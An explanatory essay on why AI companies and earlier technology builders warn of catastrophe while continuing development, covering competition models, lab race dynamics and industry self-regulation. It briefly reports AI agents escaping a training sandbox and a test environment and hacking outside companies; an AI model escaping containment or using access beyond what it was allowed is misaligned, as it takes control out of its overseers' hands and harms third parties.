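# Why the builders of dangerous technologies warn about them and keep building, and what this does to safety norms

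## What it means to warn and keep building

People leading the development of a dangerous technology have repeatedly warned in public that it could cause a catastrophe, then kept developing it. Atomic physicists did this in the 1940s, molecular biologists did it in the 1970s (after a pause), and the heads of the largest artificial intelligence companies do it today. Critics often see this as hypocrisy or salesmanship, while the builders mostly describe it as their least bad option. Both explanations leave open the practical question of whether such warnings have preceded real restraint or replaced it.

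AI companies gave an unusually plain example of warning while building on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Within hours of each other, leaders of three rival companies called for limits on what they were building (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed legislation to govern the most capable AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed shared limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, endorsed an appeal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The appeal's core principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

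None of them announced that they would stop building. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely; if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, it would stop. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argued for limits and in the same opening passage called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

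Leaders of the same three companies had signed a starker claim three and a half years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, all chief executives at the time, were among them. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

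The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do, and that a long list of possible interventions would have diluted the message. Signing it therefore committed nobody to anything. It could, however, let each signatory see who else was worried, and its preamble lists creating "common knowledge" as one of its aims.

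These warnings began before 2023. In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to a dated list of such remarks kept by the campaign group ControlAI. He co-founded OpenAI that December. Asked in October 2025 whether he still held that view, he said yes.

### Builders, warnings and restraint

A builder is a person or organisation doing leading work on a technology, with some power to slow or stop that work. A minister who can halt a programme but doesn't work on it is not a builder, and neither is a junior engineer who does brilliant work on it but can't halt it. The AI companies meet both conditions. As Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, they could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, though competition and the prospect of enormous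 stock-market flotations discourage them from doing so.

A warning is a builder's public statement that the technology it is developing could cause catastrophe. Private worry does not count. Hendrycks described the 2023 statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, which may be true of some signatories but hardly of Altman. Warnings also vary in strength. In October 2023, in a remark that ControlAI lists, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Hassabis's message of 30 November 2026, in which he hoped to work with governments "to get this balance right", is at the mild end and on its own would barely meet the definition.

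Restraint means that a builder gives up something it could have done (an experiment, a training run, a release, a weapon) because of the danger. Calling for limits is not restraint, and neither is safety research that delays nothing. In practice, the hardest part of this definition to apply is the motive. Amodei disclosed in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. The delay was restraint if the company feared what the model might do, but not if it was merely waiting for chips.

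A safety norm is a shared expectation in a field about which precautions its members should take, and colleagues or institutions back it with disapproval or sanctions. Surgeons are expected to scrub before they operate, and the operating team would object to one who refused long before a court got involved. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, described to Huamani and Chan how far AI is from having such a norm: "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

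A builder who warns of a danger is different from one who hides it. For decades American cigarette makers denied in public what their own researchers had found about smoking and disease, and in 2006 a US federal court ruled that they had defrauded the public. Their motive was clear, since candour would have reduced sales. It is harder to explain why a company would volunteer the worst about its own product. But a company that gives general warnings about the future may still not be open about the models it already has. It was a reporter, Madison Mills of Axios, who revealed in November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. VandeHei and Allen noted that Amodei confirmed some of this afterwards.

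Critics who warn from outside are a different case because they have no work of their own to give up, so there is no need to explain why they carried on. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed a letter, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that asked for a six-month halt to work on the largest AI models. The letter demanded far more than the extinction statement did two months later, and few people at the leading labs signed it. Most of those who did sign would have given up little in a halt, though they may still have been right to ask for one.

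Some people have moved between the two groups. Elon Musk signed the moratorium letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, moved in the opposite direction, leaving Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the risks.

### Why a warning may change nothing

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to hold back a risky training run. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both go ahead, each gets 1. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by going ahead whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't), so both go ahead and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead.

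Sincere public warnings from both labs would not change those payoffs, but a penalty would. With a 2-point fine for going ahead, a lab gets 2 for going ahead and 3 for holding back if the other lab holds back, or minus 1 and 0 if the other lab goes ahead. Holding back is then the better choice in either case. Amodei's remark that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" follows this logic.

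However, the conclusion depends on the numbers. If a lab is frightened enough to value a lone, dangerous victory at only 2, it would prefer to hold back as long as it could trust its rival to do the same, and would race only for fear of being left behind. A warning could matter a great deal between two such labs, provided each believed the other meant it.

Showing a belief of that sort usually takes more than words. A costly signal is an act that counts as evidence of a belief because someone without the belief would lose too much by doing it. A used-car dealer's two-year warranty is a standard example, because it is cheap for a dealer who thinks the car is sound but ruinous for one who knows it is not. By this test, a signature on the 2023 statement was weak evidence. Signing may have embarrassed some executives a little, but an executive with no fear of extinction could still have signed.

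The companies say they have since made larger sacrifices. OpenAI's founders wrote that pausing the training and testing of their most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. These sacrifices would make the companies' warnings more credible if outsiders could verify how much was given up, but so far the estimates come from the companies themselves, which want credit for them.

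It is similarly hard to tell how much a promise constrains the company that makes it. A voluntary commitment is a published promise that no outside body can enforce and that its maker can revise, such as the accord the AI labs signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, in which they agreed to police themselves. A binding rule is a law, treaty or funding condition with a penalty for breach. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, American airlines could not lawfully keep flying it, whatever they thought of the aircraft. While a promise is easy to keep, it looks much like a binding rule from outside. The difference becomes visible when keeping the promise starts to hurt the company, so we learn more from what the company did the first time that happened than from when it made the promise.

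### Three explanations, and what to ask of each case

There are three common explanations for why builders warn and keep building. The first is competition, the argument that a builder that stopped alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. The second is self-interest, the view that warnings win public favour and help companies set the terms of their own supervision. Several experts and former government evaluators interpret the warnings this way in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The third is inevitability, the belief that the technology will arrive no matter who abstains, so the only open questions are who builds it and how.

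One person can have all three reasons, and a single speech rarely shows which ones apply, but conduct might. A builder that keeps going only because its rivals do should welcome a strict rule that binds everyone, itself included. A builder acting from self-interest should prefer rules that it can afford and smaller firms cannot. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, alleged this when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (an industry shaping rules to serve itself and not the public). A builder that really thinks the technology is inevitable should doubt that any rule could do more than delay it.

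Including earlier technologies gives more cases than AI alone, and asking the same questions about each makes them comparable. Who warned, and what did they go on doing? What restraint followed, and after how long? Was it binding? What besides the warning could explain it?

The extinction statement shows why the last question is needed. The chief executives of three leading AI companies signed it, and their companies went on training more capable models. OpenAI showed apparent restraint when it paused in September 2026, more than three years after the signature. The pause was not binding, since the company chose it, and it had a much nearer cause. Constantin recounted that an AI agent had just escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A company with no views on human extinction might also have stopped to find out what had gone wrong. The signature may have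 made OpenAI's leaders readier to pause, but the escape explains the timing far better.

### The cases nobody remembers

Any collection of historical cases has a selection bias that is hard to remove. Technologies that went ahead after a warning tend to become famous, along with their builders' fears. Work that somebody dropped early, after a quiet warning, leaves no product or disaster and perhaps only a line in an archive, so the well-known cases may understate how often builders have held back.

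The distortion can be large. Suppose ten of twenty warnings led builders to abandon their work. If historians remember only two of those ten projects but nine of the ten that went ahead, a reader will find restraint in two of eleven recorded cases and put the rate at 18 per cent instead of 50. Nobody knows the real proportions for any technology, so nobody can correct the count or reliably estimate from famous cases how often warnings work.

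A project's obscurity does not prove restraint either. In the early 1960s, American engineers built and ran reactor engines for Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have flown low with an unshielded reactor on board. The government cancelled it in 1964, and few people now remember it. The danger of even test-flying the missile counted against the project, but so did the arrival of ballistic missiles that could do the same job better. Counting every forgotten project as a victory for caution would be the opposite error, overstating how often caution prevails. Some acts of restraint also become famous because they were rare, and a well-known moratorium can lead people to overlook many warnings that came to nothing.

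A related selection effect applies to people, because those who grow frightened enough may leave and no longer count as builders. Hinton's departure from Google is one example. In another, according to Huamani and Chan, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a dire warning about the threat to humanity, days before the industry's leaders called for a slowdown. The builders who warn and stay are therefore partly the people left after such departures. Either their fear was never strong enough to make them leave or they thought they could do more good from inside, and the fact that they stayed is not enough to tell which.

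## The case that stopping alone would make things worse

Builders who warn about a technology and keep building it usually defend themselves with two claims, which they often run together. The first, known as the replaceability argument, is that if one company paused, others would build the same technology anyway, so the pause would achieve little beyond changing who leads. The second is that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer through its research, example and influence. The builders need both claims, because a reckless company could also use the first to justify itself.

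### What one company's pause would achieve

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, gives the fullest version of the replaceability argument. It reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and warns that this trend points towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Favaro and Clark wrote that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that one lab pausing alone "accomplishes much less", because it would change which lab leads without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

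Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That condition would be hard to meet, because well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and each would need to check that the others had stopped. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark cited the 1987 US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but conceded that such arrangements took decades to build.

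Clark told CNN that he could see a gas pedal in the car but no brake, Quartz reported. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public that same week, so pausing alone would have been very expensive. By the company's own reasoning, it would also have been ineffective. Support for the argument extends beyond executives. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

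The labs also can't simply agree to slow down together, because competitors who jointly limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of legal action may deter labs from working together on safety, even if the fear is unfounded.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the ambitions of authoritarian states as a reason to keep building. Builders have misjudged foreign rivals before, but those states might well take the lead if every American lab stopped. If only Anthropic stopped, however, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google. The case for one company staying in the race therefore depends on its being more careful than its American competitors, whatever China is doing.

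A recent economic model offers a bleaker version of the replaceability argument. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a losing bet on average. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

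However, the same model undermines the idea that one company's restraint changes nothing. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment does have to be convincing, and a lab that could restart its training run next month has committed to very little. Still, the replaceability argument assumes that rivals would carry on at the same speed, and they might not. It also doesn't rule out short delays, which leave the competitors in mostly the same order. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic itself took such a delay that autumn.

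### The race to the top

Amodei calls the more ambitious claim the "race to the top", his theory that a careful company at the front pushes its rivals to adopt better safety practices. In September he described it as a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast. Anthropic would show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and AI companies would come to compete on safety. In November he denied that this meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

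He named several ways it works. Anthropic publishes safety methods that its competitors can copy, and detailed risk analyses that he thinks improve public oversight. In his most concrete example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

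The recruitment story is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce enough to choose their employers. But it is Amodei's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think it values, so rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about.

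Embedded evaluators are a better-documented example. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's almost immediate reply that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". The theory predicts this response, though Anthropic's example may not be the only cause. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had for weeks been discussing the need to pace AI development, and the company had disclosed in July that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. Even so, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a mostly hostile critique by a pseudonymous writer, credits Anthropic with probably having improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

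A leading company also has the most capable models to study. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree. Studying their risks, he wrote, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a careful lab that dropped out in 2023 would have given up its influence to gain time that nobody could yet use well.

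Amodei wrote in November that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that it still works from further back, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz used both concessions against him, arguing that a company that races for capability in order to lead on safety induces others to race too, and that it could have set its example from second place. How strong this objection is depends on how much more influence a company gains by leading. If OpenAI would have copied the evaluators even with Anthropic in third place, Anthropic didn't need to be first.

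*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race by September 2026. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. The race to the top needs Anthropic at or near the front, so neither fact refutes it, but both put it in tension with the replaceability argument. The further ahead a company gets, the harder it is to argue that its work would have happened at the same pace without it.

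Every new entrant can also make this argument for itself. Altman was already warning about superhuman AI when he co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety. They may have been right that their company would be more careful, but they also gave OpenAI another competitor to stay ahead of.

### How competition wears safety down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how much harm extra competitors can do. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly, so a level of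 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, much as nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI would be to build. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is better than losing to a rival by s × e, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain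 no longer exceeds the cost, at

s = μ / (en),

or stay at complete safety if μ is at least en. With μ at 2 and full enmity, five teams settle on a safety level of 0.4, a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The risk is 50 per cent with four teams, 33 per cent with three and zero with two.

More surprisingly, knowledge usually adds to the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When every team knows every capability, the leader is only as careful as its margin over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous even between strong teams. Applying the paper's formulas with μ at 2 gives these risks of disaster:

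| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

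In most settings, though, the race is safer with one team fewer, which weakens the case for joining it to make it safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quoted, similarly promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

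But the model includes no team that is careful by conviction, which is what the builders say sets them apart. Its teams all have the same enmity and draw their capabilities from the same range, and their care depends entirely on the competition they face. The model therefore can't show what the world would lose if a team with such convictions left. The newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues comes closer, because it allows for a cautious public project. A government-backed developer that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private firms to be more careful. Anthropic hopes to have much the same effect, but it has investors who want it to win the race.

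### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more whatever the opponent did: 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The company that had gone further won a prize of 100 units, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent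 depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next move. If a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 per cent. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker.

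These results fit the builders' description of competitive pressure, but they support the idea of a race to the top less clearly. When one side played Safe, the other became more likely to switch to Safe, so setting an example may work. But if falling behind makes people reckless, a careful company that takes the lead could make its pursuers less careful.

The experiment is only modest evidence for any of this. The patterns emerged after the planned tests had failed, and they are associations that may not be causal. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Two unsafe players also earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so mutual recklessness was less obviously a mistake than it would be in a real race that risked catastrophe. No player could leave, so the experiment did not test the effect of stopping alone.

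### How much would leaving slow the race?

Builders and their critics disagree about how much a careful lab's departure would reduce the risk from its rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the careful lab leads and 20 per cent if its rival does. If the careful lab stays, it has an even chance of leading, so the overall risk is 15 per cent. If it leaves, the rival leads and the risk is 20 per cent, unless the departure slows the race and gives the rival more time for safety. Leaving is better only if it cuts the rival's risk by more than a quarter, to below 15 per cent.

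A commenter in the forum discussion *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* wrote that staying makes sense if a lab's advantage in alignment, meaning its ability to make AI behave as intended, "outweighs the overall acceleration to the industry" that the lab causes. If the careful lab leads with probability p, and the risk is a when it leads and b when its rival does, then leaving is better when it cuts the rival's risk by a fraction greater than p(1 − a/b).

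The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Leaving has to cut the rival's risk by more than 40 per cent if the careful lab has an 80 per cent chance of leading, but by only just over 10 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. A lab that is only slightly safer than its rival, with a risk of 18 per cent against 20, should leave if doing so cuts the rival's risk by more than 5 per cent. A race to the top raises the threshold. If the careful lab's example lowers the rival's risk from 20 to 16 per cent, but only while the lab stays, then staying carries a 13 per cent risk, and leaving would have to cut the rival's original risk by more than 35 per cent.

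Nobody has measured how much the departure of a real AI company would cut the risk. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the size of the cut could depend heavily on the number of competitors. With full enmity, μ at 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the departure of one of five teams lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent. In the original example, that cut of a sixth is too small to justify leaving. The departure of one of four teams lowers the risk from 50 to 33 per cent, a cut of a third, which is enough.

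The assumption that the careful lab's risk is 10 per cent also needs defending. Being ahead makes AI safer only if the leader can use some of its lead to take precautions, and CA23 expected Anthropic to have less than a month to use this way. Amodei thought a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he hoped to gain that time by coordinating with other companies. With so little time for precautions, the careful lab's risk could be close to its rival's, and even a small slowdown would then favour leaving.

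Much of the evidence for these estimates is held inside the labs, by people whose answer also determines whether they should give up their work. They can be honest and still get it wrong. If four labs each believe that they are half as dangerous as any of the others, at most one of them can be right, but all four will conclude that they should keep building and will end up racing each other.

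## The case that warnings serve the builders' interests

Builders say they warn because they are worried and keep building because stopping alone would do little good. Critics reply that the warnings are also good for business in four ways: they advertise the product's power, draw attention away from harms AI already causes, invite rules only large companies can afford, and earn trust that keeps stricter rules away. A critic often makes several of these claims at once, but they need different evidence, and the last two imply opposite effects on regulation.

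### Advertising and distraction

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has said that "doomsaying is great marketing." Writing in Undark soon after the 2023 extinction statement, he argued that a technology powerful enough to end humanity sounds like one that no business or government can risk ignoring. Cigarette makers could not have advertised this way, because causing lung cancer doesn't make a cigarette more appealing, but the ability that makes an AI model dangerous is often the one being sold. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, and a bank's head of security could easily have seen that as a reason to want it.

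Competitors make the same charge. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and likened it to exaggerating a danger before selling the remedy. Altman had signed the extinction statement himself and was competing for the same customers, but he may still have been right.

According to the distraction claim, warnings about future harms draw public attention away from existing ones. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that AI executives instead changed the subject to a harm that had not happened yet. He noted that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 European Commission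 document listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. He wrote that some months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

Calo argued that companies might prefer to focus on the distant danger of extinction because reducing bias, errors and job losses costs money now. He suspected that mitigating extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

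The sequence of events Kayser-Bril describes doesn't show what caused them. European governments had other reasons to want a weaker law, including the hope of building their own AI companies. The final AI Act also imposed duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done, so talk of catastrophe did not simply displace regulation. Parliaments do have limited time, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people who worry about extinction worry less about discrimination.

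### Two opposite kinds of lobbying

David Sacks, who called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", had made a more specific accusation in June. According to Fudan University, he argued that Anthropic was using talk of risk to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models, which anyone can download and run. This kind of claim rests on the fact that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. An annual audit costing $5 million would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half at a start-up with revenue of $10 million.

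If Sacks is right, we would expect companies that warn to lobby for strict and expensive laws. If warnings mainly earn trust that keeps regulation away, we would expect the same companies to make promises and lobby against laws, so evidence for one claim is usually evidence against the other.

The chemical industry has used voluntary action both to discourage regulation and to encourage it, as the economist Thomas Lyon described in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003). The industry's trade association used a voluntary programme to discourage new laws that would have raised everyone's costs. DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerant gases known as CFCs, encouraged regulation instead. In 1988, after new evidence that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs,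 to require a complete phase-out by 2000. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes. Its pledge gave regulators a believable sign that replacing CFCs would be affordable, which ordinary lobbying could not have done.

Lyon's explanation was that whole industries act together to avoid regulation, while single firms seek an advantage over rivals. By that reasoning, Anthropic looks more like DuPont when it asks for a law on its own, and the AI labs look more like the trade association when they make a joint accord.

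A weak law could both burden a company's rivals and head off stricter rules. Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic little, force its rivals to catch up and let legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem. The suspicion is coherent, but a critic who treats support for any law as capture and opposition to any law as pre-emption has a theory that no behaviour could contradict. A company's position on a bill is better evidence of its motives when the bill would make it spend more on safety than it already does.

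### Volunteering just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how firms can keep regulation away by cleaning up voluntarily before the public decides whether to fight for a law. People who want a law have to organise, gather information and lobby. Firms can therefore prevent one by doing just enough that the remaining gain isn't worth a campaign, even if that achieves less than the law would.

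Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would bring the public benefits worth $60 million, and that a campaign to pass it would cost $20 million and certainly succeed. If the firms do nothing, the public campaigns and gains $40 million overall. If the firms volunteer a clean-up worth $41 million, the law would add only $19 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. In general, if the law is worth B and the campaign costs c, the firms must volunteer slightly more than B − c to prevent a campaign. A better-organised public can campaign for less, so it gets more from the firms. If the campaign cost $10 million, they would have to volunteer just over $50 million. If it cost more than $60 million, the firms would face no threat and volunteer nothing.

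Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases more where membership of conservation groups was higher, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

In the example, everyone gains from the voluntary clean-up. The public is $1 million better off than if it had paid for a campaign, and the firms get a cheaper clean-up and avoid a political fight. The air is still dirtier than the law would have made it, so the public's gain comes entirely from avoiding the cost of the campaign.

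That result depends on the public knowing what it is getting. If the firms announce a clean-up worth $41 million and deliver one worth $10 million, people who stayed out of politics because of the announcement lose $30 million. In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a model that adds boycotts and an active regulator, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also makes everyone wait longer. Lyon was reassured that disappointed citizens can return to politics later with their resources unspent. That is reasonable for a polluted river, but much less so for an irreversible catastrophe.

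Real people may also be easier to satisfy than the public in the model. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked about strict measures, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, and then asked again after describing a voluntary programme. The programmes were either demanding (70 per cent recycled content) or modest (30 per cent), and covered either every company or only half. They used the answers to simulate political contests. Supporters of strict regulation won 68 per cent of these without a voluntary programme, but only 16 per cent when every company joined a modest one (Malhotra 2019). When every company joined a demanding programme, the figure fell to 4 per cent. Programmes that left out much of the industry made little difference.

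This suggests that Anthropic's own safety policies, however good, would do little to prevent a law. A joint promise by all the leading labs could do much more, even if it required little of them.

But the model also raises a problem for the critics, because a company that wants to avoid regulation would normally play the danger down. A frightening warning makes a law look more valuable. If a warning raises the law's value in the example from $60 million to $100 million, the firms have to volunteer more than $80 million instead of more than $40 million. Warnings can therefore keep regulation away only if they have some other effect too, such as making the companies seem so candid that people overrate their promises, or making the subject seem too technical for anyone else to govern.

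### Responsible Care after Bhopal

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is a good test of what such promises achieve, because American plants must report their toxic emissions. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to take part.

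The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. Firms also assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had not expelled any member for falling short when King and Lenox examined its record in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

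King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Members were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. But the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study therefore found no sign that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

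The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggested this may be because the programme turned outside attention towards the firms that had not joined.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a later study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt better with the problem that firms choose whether to join. For firms with several plants, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a firm's other sites. Political pressure in New Jersey, for instance, might push Dow Chemical into the programme without directly changing emissions at its Louisiana plant. They found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and plant size, rose by 7 to 9 per cent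 relative to comparable plants, which would cancel about a year of the average plant's progress.

Responsible Care may have done better at preventing accidents. In a companion study, the same two researchers estimated that membership substantially reduced them. Firms may have followed the parts of the programme that also protected themselves, since an explosion is very expensive for the plant's owner, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

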